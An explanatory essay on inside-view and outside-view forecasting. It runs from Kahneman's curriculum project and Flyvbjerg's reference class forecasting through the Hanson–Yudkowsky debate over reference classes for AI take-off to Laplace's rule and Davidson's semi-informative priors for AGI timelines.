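# Inside-view and outside-view reasoning about speculative technological risks and extraordinary future events

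## What the inside view and the outside view are

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the causes that may affect the outcome. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. Psychologists drew the distinction while studying ordinary projects such as textbooks and student theses. Others have since used it in arguments about events that have never happened, especially the prospect that a machine far more intelligent than humans could end human control of the world. The two views often lead to different forecasts of such events, because the detailed argument for the danger may look strong even though many earlier prophecies of catastrophe did not come true.

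### The curriculum committee

The usual illustration comes from a project of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's that went badly. In the 1970s he persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education to back a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. As he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, his team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

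Kahneman then asked Fox how much longer other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox, somewhat embarrassed, replied that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could not think of any among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average. Fox had known this history when he made his own estimate minutes earlier, but he had not connected it with the forecast, and his estimate had been similar to everyone else's.

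The team talked it over briefly and carried on. The textbook took them eight years to finish. By then Kahneman had left the project and the country, the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Eight years is within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and rightly says it should not count as evidence for the method, because Fox was working from memory on a handful of cases. Kahneman instead argues for the outside view on general grounds. A large project can go wrong in many ways (his team ran into divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies). Each is too improbable for a planner to include, but the chance that at least one of them happens is high. The history of similar projects already includes the effect of such mishaps, even though nobody can list them in advance.

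In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) defined the two terms in the sense that later writers adopted. On their account, the inside view anchors a prediction on plans and scenarios, and people adopt it because they tend to treat each problem as unique. The outside view bases the prediction on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar", without considering the details of the case or trying to foresee the project's history step by step. That set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. Fox's reference class was the curriculum teams he could remember, and his base rate of failure was 40 per cent.

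Kahneman credits himself and his collaborator Amos Tversky with coining the terms "inside view" and "outside view", while Dan Lovallo says in McKinsey's interview *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with them in about 1993. The idea dates back at least to 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky distinguished "singular" information, about the task at hand, from "distributional" information, about how long similar tasks had taken.

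### The planning fallacy

Fox's colleagues committed what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology undergraduates who were close to finishing an honours thesis for their best estimate of when they would submit it. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still had not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their predicted date. The students also predicted a date on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met it.

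Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. So their inside view was good for ranking the theses by completion time but bad for estimating how long they would take on average.

In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About three quarters of what they said concerned the future, nearly all of it plans for finishing the work, and about 7 per cent concerned their past experience. To get students to draw more on past experience, Buehler and his colleagues gave 123 of them a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and split them into three groups. The first group only made a prediction. The second first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third recalled the same thing, worked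 out what date it implied for this assignment, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and tied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. Tying it to the present task removed the optimism, but the typical error stayed the same size, and these students finished later than predicted about as often as earlier. Popular accounts tend to omit that the students reported typically finishing about one day before a deadline. Buehler and colleagues note that predictions based on that figure alone would have been far too pessimistic. In a final experiment, observers who predicted when other students would finish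 made more use of past experience and erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how long the students would take.

Two later experiments by the same psychologists became better known, partly through the essay *Planning Fallacy* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and was one of the earliest people to warn of danger from advanced AI. In his retelling, one group of Christmas shoppers described in detail where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished three days before, so the group that planned in more detail made the worse forecast. Yudkowsky also reports that Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished.

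Yudkowsky advises asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, however unreasonable it sounds. He limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, and doubts that it would help with something on the scale of Denver's airport, which opened 16 months late.

### Reference class forecasting

Planners turned the outside view into an official procedure for large public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads, with no improvement over the 70 years covered by his data. He blames optimism, and also promoters who deliberately understate costs so that their project wins funding over its rivals. Bad data or crude models, he argues, would instead produce errors that scatter around zero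 and shrink with time.

Bent Flyvbjerg, then a planning researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, called his remedy reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough that the projects really are comparable.
2. Collect the outcomes of those projects and turn them into a probability distribution, for example of cost overruns.
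3. Place the new project in that distribution and read off the most likely result, along with the spread around it.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes how it works for a road. If the funding body will accept a 50 per cent risk of an overrun, it adds 15 per cent to the promoter's estimate. If it will accept only a 20 per cent risk, it adds 32 per cent. For a railway, the uplift at the 50 per cent risk level is 40 per cent. Nobody has to work out what will go wrong, or whether the promoter is deluded or lying, because the uplift comes from completed projects whose promoters had the same failings.

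Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts using details of the case. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess the average height of women there, and should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Practitioners are more wary of adjustments, since every promoter has reasons why their own project is different. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can bring the original bias back, and that planners should make them only on strong evidence that a project is better or worse than its predecessors.

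### Adjusting a base rate with Bayes' rule

Probability theory has an exact rule for such adjustments, Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before counting the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

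Sixty per cent of Fox's teams finished, which gives prior odds of 3 to 2 that Kahneman's team would finish its textbook. The new evidence is Fox's opinion that this team was below average. If an expert gives this verdict half as often (an invented figure) on teams that go on to finish as on teams that go on to fail, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the posterior odds are 3 to 4. The chance of finishing drops from 60 per cent to about 43 per cent.

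The same arithmetic explains why the team's sense of good progress should have counted for so little. The teams that later gave up had presumably also felt, after a year, that things were going well. Evidence that is equally probable whether a team finishes or gives up has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid, detailed and sincere the team's reasons for confidence are.

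In this example, the outside view supplies the prior, and facts about the particular case come in as likelihood ratios. Fox could base the prior on a count of some past teams. But the same multiplication can be done with a made-up prior, and the result looks just as precise.

### How "outside view" widened

The term spread from psychology and planning into debates about AI, and its meaning spread too. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, tried to pin down what people now used it for. Kokotajlo is a forecaster of AI progress who had earlier urged his colleagues to take the outside view more often. From his memory of several hundred conversations he drew up a list of practices that people described that way:

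- reference class forecasting, in the sense above;
- trend extrapolation, such as extending the curve of world economic output to guess when a machine will match humans at most intellectual work;
- mixing methods, where a forecaster gets answers in several ways and averages them with weights chosen by feel;
- bias correction, as when someone notices that people who think AI matters have gathered around him, and pushes his own predicted dates later to compensate;
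- deference to the many, whether through expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom;
- distrust of weirdness, which means marking a claim down because it sounds like science fiction or the creed of a doomsday cult (the programmer Maciej Cegłowski built a well-known talk on such resemblances);
- priors, where someone calls an event improbable from the start, at times on nothing but intuition.

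His list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes causal models and expert knowledge, but also deference to a trusted few. Trend extrapolation is on this list as well as the "outside view" list, but here it must come with an argument for choosing that trend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's numerical model of AI timelines also appears on both lists.

Kokotajlo thinks that each of these practices has its place, but he objects when people give the other six the reputation that reference class forecasting earned in experiments and forecasting tournaments. When someone told him that a thing seemed unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what that meant. Sometimes the person had a reference class with a dataset behind it, and sometimes they meant only that the idea sounded odd. He guesses that about a fifth of uses involve a reference class at all. Bias correction illustrates the problem.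 Flyvbjerg takes the size of his correction from completed projects, whereas a person who shifts an estimate "because people here are biased" picks both the bias and the size of the shift by intuition, which the method was supposed to keep in check. Yudkowsky added, and Kokotajlo agreed, that people often call a loose analogy a reference class, when a real one needs a larger sample and a much closer resemblance.

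Kokotajlo proposed that people permanently stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the particular practice instead. One reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that nobody should give up a useful concept for that reason. Kokotajlo had borrowed the idea of "tabooing" a word, which originally meant doing without it for a while to see what one meant by it. The reviewer thought that tabooing words permanently had made some conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the milder advice of asking people what they mean very sensible, but stood by his own.

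Another reader saw a real difference between the two lists. He thought the outside-view practices rely on patterns and the general shape of things, while the inside-view practices rely on mechanisms and specific claims about how things work, so he kept using both terms. But he agreed that the term "outside view" had given too much authority to the economist Robin Hanson's model of history as a few great jumps in growth, which Hanson had set against Yudkowsky's forecasts, and he denied that the label has any scientific backing. He thus granted most of what Kokotajlo had asked for. Sorting arguments into patterns and mechanisms doesn't show how strong they are, since an argument from patterns can rest on a table of several hundred finished roads or on a hunch about cults.

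The difference matters most when there is no record of similar cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new technologies. Kokotajlo opens his essay with a colleague's remark that people can only study machine intelligence take-off from the outside, since nobody has ever seen one. He thought the reverse was true, because the outside view would work far better if there had been many take-offs to count. Fox could look back at other curriculum teams, and the students at their old assignments. It is an open question which of the seven practices, if any, has earned trust for forecasting something that would be the first of its kind.

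## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Every outside view begins with a choice of past cases. Kahneman and Fox hardly noticed making this choice, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison for theirs. A machine that can improve its own design has no such obvious comparison, and Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from 2005 to 2010 about whether any past cases are comparable to it.

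### The first exchange

Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to a mailing list about future technology, quoted a review of Kahneman and Tversky's work and applied it to technical change. He suggested that people may overestimate such change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation and don't check how long similar innovations took.

Yudkowsky (2005) replied under the same title that no past situation was similar enough to AI. An outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one unchanging source, like repeated rolls of a die. Looser comparisons are analogies, which people tend to pick after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who put a number on the date was bound to fail.

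Hanson found this far too strict and proposed a class made up of predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Somebody could collect such predictions, count how many came true and note how long they took. A regression, which estimates how much each characteristic contributes to an outcome, could then account for other features of the predictions.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show. He asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source listed the members of the class, so whoever compiled them would have to decide what counted, and would more easily remember successes or failures depending on the case they wanted to make. Yudkowsky thought a real outside view was quick and easy to get, by looking up a statistical paper or asking an expert what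 happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

Hanson (2005) pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such standard, and that they had warned that people treat important problems as unique even when useful comparisons exist. He argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement, much as simple linear formulas often predict better than human experts.

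The comparison with linear formulas helps him less than it seems to. Psychologists found that these formulas beat experts at tasks like predicting students' grades, where they had plenty of outcomes to check against. Hanson's class of unprecedented predictions might have provided a similar check on forecasts about AI, but nobody in the exchange compiled the cases.

### Hanson's growth modes

Three years later, Hanson (2008) proposed a reference class with numerical data in *Outside View of Singularity*. Writers on the future use "singularity" for a sudden break with earlier trends, usually one caused by machine intelligence. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the next singularity imagined the details of how it might happen. He looked instead for earlier ones and counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. After each of them, something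 that had been growing at a steady rate began to grow much faster.

The figures come from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000. He took the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world product (the value of everything the world produces) and replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures from genetics, which put the human population at about 10,000 people two million years ago. He then fitted the series with a sum of exponential curves, or modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Each new mode starts small, grows faster than the old one and eventually dominates the total. The first entry is for the size of the largest animal brains rather than economic output. These brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

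Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the speed-up at each transition. Dividing the economy's current doubling time of 15 years by the same speed-up gives a forecast of the next mode's doubling time.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | 37 days |
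| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | 20 days |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | 96 days |

On this arithmetic, the world economy would come to double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself predicted faster growth, with a doubling time of between a week and a month. He repeated this prediction in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), although the past speed-ups he gave there, of 60 to 250 times, also imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

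The discrepancy probably comes from Hanson's preferred version of the model, which lets one mode blend gradually into the next. In that version, the industrial economy's true doubling time is 6.3 years, which the world had not yet reached. Starting from 6.3 years, the three past speed-ups give doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson also tested both versions using only data up to 1900. The simple sum of curves predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold, so the preferred version, which gives the faster forecast, did worse, although its estimate of the industrial doubling time was nearly the same with the shorter data.

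Even someone who accepts the class has to decide which growth modes belong in it, and this choice matters more because it can move the forecast from weeks to years. The simple sum fitted the data well only with an extra curve between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson regarded this curve as a by-product of a slow transition, and the table above leaves it out. If it is counted as a separate mode, it splits the last jump into two smaller speed-ups of about 15 and 4 times, and the next doubling time could then be one year or four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

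The timing is even less certain. Hanson estimated that the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next transition overdue. Brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts 16 doublings, the next transition should come by around 2075.

Other people see no separate modes in the same history. On one reading, the hyperbolic growth hypothesis discussed in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output for most of history, so growth accelerated continuously. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson's best fit reached it in 2004, and a well-known 1960 paper in *Science* named Friday 13 November 2026 in its title. Both dates had passed by December 2026. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth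 trends* finds that history supports the possibility of a radical speed-up, but also that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

Hanson used the class to predict how large an advantage early adopters would gain, as well as to estimate a growth rate. Some people, including Yudkowsky, feared that a single AI in somebody's basement could become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson argued that early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each transition. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours traded with it and copied it. He expected that trend to continue as societies share more information and depend more on each other. When Hanson and Yudkowsky compared estimates that November, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming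 overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

Hanson was not very sure of the pattern. He wrote in the magazine article that people would be fools to confidently expect all past patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. He later called the article's published opening a bit too bold. In his last draft, he had written that the economy "may" go through a break as dramatic as farming or industry, but in the printed text he expected a more dramatic one.

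### Patterns against mechanisms

Yudkowsky (2008) answered the growth-mode post with a parody, *The Outside View's Domain*. In *Phaedo*, Plato has Socrates argue that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so the living must likewise come from the dead, and souls must survive. In the parody, whenever an opponent objects that death differs from sleep, Plato replies that people who stress differences are taking the inside view, which research has discredited. The opponent then asks why life is not like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, and neither can persuade the other. Yudkowsky takes a large number of plausible reference classes as a warning that an outside view may not give a good estimate.

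The dialogue also contains the best reply to Yudkowsky. If people may reject a comparison class because their own case works differently internally, every software manager will say that his project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. Yudkowsky's spokesman answers that such managers are fools and that nothing can be done about it. He may be right, but his answer doesn't help anyone judge when a claim to be different is sound.

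The two men continued the argument that November in posts later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky now divided forecasting problems by how much people understand about them. A detailed inside view works without precedents for a moon rocket, because engineers understand every part precisely and can calculate the rocket's path before anyone has flown one. The outside view does better for textbooks and similar projects, which resemble earlier ones and run into unforeseen trouble. He thought both methods fail for something new with different causes at work, where people can at most reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions when the evidence is lopsided. He called this the weak inside view.

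Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The trend had held for decades, and he would not have bet against it lasting from 2008 to 2015. But the engineers who kept it going were humans thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he argued, the old rate would be a poor guide to the new one, because the cause of the trend would have changed. He would expect faster progress but would not say how much faster. Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if Hanson's own series of growth modes did not continue, and Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

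Hanson disliked the contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. He argued that every comparison leaves out most details, and that a good one keeps the details that suit its purpose. A hammer's volume and mass determine how burdensome it is to carry in a tool kit, while its texture and colour affect how it would look on a wall, so comparing it with a mask by colour is sensible only when choosing a decoration. He thought that growth economics supplied suitable features for comparing AI with farming and industry, and that thousands of researchers had tested those features over decades.

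Yudkowsky replied that people know volume and mass matter because they picture someone packing and carrying the hammer. They can tell in the same way that shape matters, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is a nuisance to carry. People therefore need a view about causes before they can choose which features to compare. This is a strong objection to presenting a reference class as free of theory. Hanson had grouped brains, farming and industry together because they sped up growth, and someone with a different theory of what drives history would have grouped events differently.

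Hanson could still answer that his theory had been tested on real data. Yudkowsky held that the great breaks in history come when something changes the process that produces improvements, as sex changed natural selection and science changed human thought. Hanson tried to test this, taking it to predict that growth rose most with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and less with writing and science. But the growth data show jumps of similar size for humans, farming and industry, and writing did not cause farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Yudkowsky said he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that population is a poor measure of improvement, since wolves that evolved to hunt better but needed more food might become fewer. Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his theory to, if not the historical record. Yudkowsky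 said he wanted to use it only for easy, qualitative questions, which makes his claim more modest but also very hard to check before the event.

### Reference class tennis

In early 2010 a writer with the username taw applied the outside view to the same subject on the forum Less Wrong and reached a third answer. Yudkowsky (2010) recounts in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that taw classed belief in a singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Such beliefs supposedly had a success rate of 0 per cent, so readers could dismiss this one without further consideration.

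The figure of 0 per cent did not come from a count, and it depends on what qualifies as a new world, since industry transformed daily life within a few generations and some people predicted it. A class defined by the novel feature of a case will also contain only failures until the first success, as the class of flying machines did until the Wright brothers flew.

Yudkowsky then offered a class of his own to show how easy it was to construct one. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolution's designs to human ones, as huge changes in how design happens. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will turn out to be far too conservative.

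| Who chose the class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | No transformation |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | A much faster world economy, with gains spread fairly widely |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break larger than farming or industry |

At most one of these forecasts can be right. Yudkowsky expected a sudden advance by a single AI, and said that if this happened, people would say afterwards that AI had been like the origin of life and unlike farming. If Hanson's forecast came true, they would say the opposite, and if nothing happened, they would compare the predictions to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's reference class with a new one. He preferred to avoid it and make weak,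 vague predictions from causes.

The comments under his essay contain another exchange about which past cases to use. Hanson said that the obvious class for a first meeting with aliens was previous contacts. Someone asked why he did not instead look for a trend in the same contacts, with them becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend it to predict extremely peaceful aliens.

The essay's main complaint was that people used the phrase "outside view" to end discussion. Yudkowsky quoted a 2008 post in which Hanson said that people favour inside views partly because these show off their knowledge, and told readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception. Hanson called the charge unfair, saying that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and that his replies had gone well beyond projecting one growth jump from the last three. He added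 that pointing out that a kind of argument tends to be weak is different from trying to end a conversation. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson usually did not try to end conversations, but maintained that he had in this post. Hanson had asked readers of the post to keep "a wary open mind", so he never told anyone to stop arguing. But he did give readers a motive to attribute to anyone who objected, before they had heard the objection.

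### The philosophers' version of the problem

Philosophers knew about this difficulty, which they call the reference class problem, long before anyone applied it to AI. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the case does not determine which frequency is its probability. For example, 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners live to 80 at different rates, and a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to all three groups.

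In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Flyvbjerg gives much the same advice in his first step for railways and roads. It works when one class contains the other, as roads include British motorways. The narrowest class for self-improving AI has no past members, so a forecaster has to widen it, which can be done in many ways. Widening it to "things that speed up growth" leads to Hanson's class, and widening it to "things that people have prophesied" leads to taw's. Neither class contains the other, so a forecaster can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them.

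Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty is not confined to people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which resemblances should guide those beliefs. He proposed treating conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing given another, as the basic kind. Put that way, each of the three forecasts says what to expect of AI given only that it belongs to a certain class. All three could be correct as conditional statements. They still leave open what to expect given everything known about AI, including what people know about how it works. (Some forecasters avoid classes of events altogether and calculate a starting probability from the number of years or attempts without success, but they too must choose what to count.)

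### Testing the rules for choosing

Yudkowsky's essay contains the strictest rule. He wrote that an outside view is safe when there are many past cases, similar forces are at work in each, and the new case is at least as similar to them as they are to each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. Students' homework easily meets these conditions. If a student finished one or two days before each of her last three deadlines, it is reasonable to expect the same again, even if she says this time is different.

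The likeness requirement is weak by itself, because a class of very different cases meets it more easily than a class of similar ones. The origin of life and the invention of human design differ so much that AI hardly stands out beside them. The requirements for many cases and similar forces are stricter, and none of the three classes in the table meets both. Yudkowsky's has two members and Hanson's has four, one of which measures brains. Taw's may have hundreds, but including AI among them assumes that an engineering forecast succeeds or fails for the same reasons as a prophecy. The rule therefore gives no forecast of AI, which was Yudkowsky's position in 2005. Its drawback is that promoters and project managers can also claim that different forces are at work in their case.

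Another rule is to fix the class before anyone knows what answer it will give. Britain's transport department does this by compiling its table of overruns before a promoter proposes a new railway. Hanson's growth modes satisfy the rule fairly well. He worked them out, mostly from other people's data, a decade before he used them against the idea of an AI in a basement. Still, he knew the history when he decided where one mode ended and the next began. The class of unprecedented predictions that he improvised in 2005 does badly by this rule, as do taw's class and the one Yudkowsky made up to illustrate the game. But the rule guards only against bias, so a class fixed in advance can still be irrelevant, such as the class of people whose names end in N.

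Averaging several classes with equal weights lets people pull the result towards their favourite class by splitting it into more pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taw's class gives a 0 per cent chance of a new growth mode this century, Hanson's gives 60 per cent and Yudkowsky's 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent. But taw could reasonably split his class into religious, political and technological prophecies, each with a success rate of zero, and the average of the resulting five classes would be 30 per cent, without any new evidence. Anyone who uses unequal weights instead has to justify them.

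Hanson's regression would have dealt with this properly, because the recorded outcomes would set the weights. But it needs a long list of past forecasts with known results, and four growth modes are too few to fit it. Without such a list, averaging may still protect a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad class, but the result depends on judgement about which classes to include.

Yudkowsky also suggested listing the underlying events without labels such as "singularity" or "outside view", then asking how much they imply about the case at hand. A student's last three finishing dates imply a good deal about the fourth. The doubling times of the farming population (860 years) and the hunting population (230,000 years) imply much less about a machine that redesigns itself. This is a useful check on rhetoric, but two people can look at the same list and still disagree about how much it implies,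 as Yudkowsky and Hanson did.

### Electricity, the internet and AI

In 2026, people are debating whether AI should be compared with electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that it should. Both inventions changed a great deal, but over decades, and people stayed in charge throughout.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson separates the few innovations that began a new growth mode from famous ones that did not, such as fire, writing, computers and plastics. He notes that no particular technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. Anyone who groups AI with electricity and the internet is in effect placing it in the larger group of innovations that did not begin a new growth mode, and the record of that group gives no reason to expect one from AI.

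Hanson puts human-level machine intelligence in the other group because of how it would affect the economy. Wages take about two thirds of income in rich countries, so human labour is the scarce input in almost everything the economy makes. A better power source or a cheaper material improves one part of production, whereas a machine that can do most human work would affect all of it. Hanson is using a view about mechanisms to decide which past cases are relevant, much as Yudkowsky said people do.

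The argument for comparing AI with electricity also needs a mechanism. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because people had to redesign buildings, machines and jobs around them. If managers, regulators and customers still set the pace at which firms can use AI, electricity is a good comparison. If AI systems do most of the redesigning themselves, the cause of the delay has changed, and past delays are a poor guide for the same reason that Yudkowsky gave about Moore's law. Finding out which of these is happening requires evidence about what slows the adoption of AI, rather than a longer list of past inventions.

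## Setting a probability for something that has never happened

A forecaster who finds no comparable past cases can still count the times an event could have happened and did not. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability, using the sunrise as his example. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. If they take the share of days on which it rose as the probability of a sunrise tomorrow, they get 100 per cent after only three days, which is far too confident.

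### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the probability of success on the next trial is then:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. Three sunrises in three days give the next sunrise a probability of 4/5. For an event that has never happened, s is zero and the rule gives 1/(n + 2), which shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero.

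Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 they had gone 64 years without building AGI. Under the rule, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20 per cent.

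Tom Davidson, who wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not believe this figure. The same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Because the rule's starting estimate is much too high, its estimate after 64 failures is still too high. The rule takes only past failures into account, but anyone in 1956 could also have pointed out that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

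The estimate also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91 per cent with one-year trials, 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials, even though changing the unit adds no information about AI. The two imaginary trials hardly matter when a record contains plenty of successes and failures, but when it contains no successes, the imaginary success is the only one in the calculation.

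### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The forecaster has to decide when serious attempts began, what counts as a trial, how probable success was on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that probability. If the first-trial chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes. Laplace set v at 1, and Davidson mostly does too. With v at 1, setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. A smaller v makes each failure lower the probability more.

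If each year since 1956 counts as a trial at achieving AGI, and the first-year chance of success is 1/300, then after 64 failures the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. So the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 after 64 failures |
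|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16/81, or 20% |
| 1/100 | 16/179, or 9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379, or 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 16/1,079, or 1.5% |

The result depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates from reference classes. One is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Another is technology that transforms work and society, which appears much less often. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but calls all his arguments for it fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The method is therefore still open to dispute over which past cases to use.

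A forecaster can keep the choice of time unit from changing the estimate by fixing the chance over a longer period, say 10 per cent in the first 20 years, and working backwards to the chance for the first trial. Monthly trials then start with a smaller chance each than yearly ones, and the two versions agree.

The calculation also shows that 64 years of failure lower the probability only slightly. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of success within 16 years was 16/315 at the outset, about 5 per cent, and about 4 per cent by 2021. Because the failures since 1956 make so little difference, Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance well below 5 per cent must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

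Measuring effort by the work of researchers instead raises his central estimate from 4 to 8 per cent, and measuring it by the computing power used to develop AI raises it to 15 per cent, because both were growing so fast that many trials would fit into the next few years. His overall estimate, which combines these versions and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8 per cent. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

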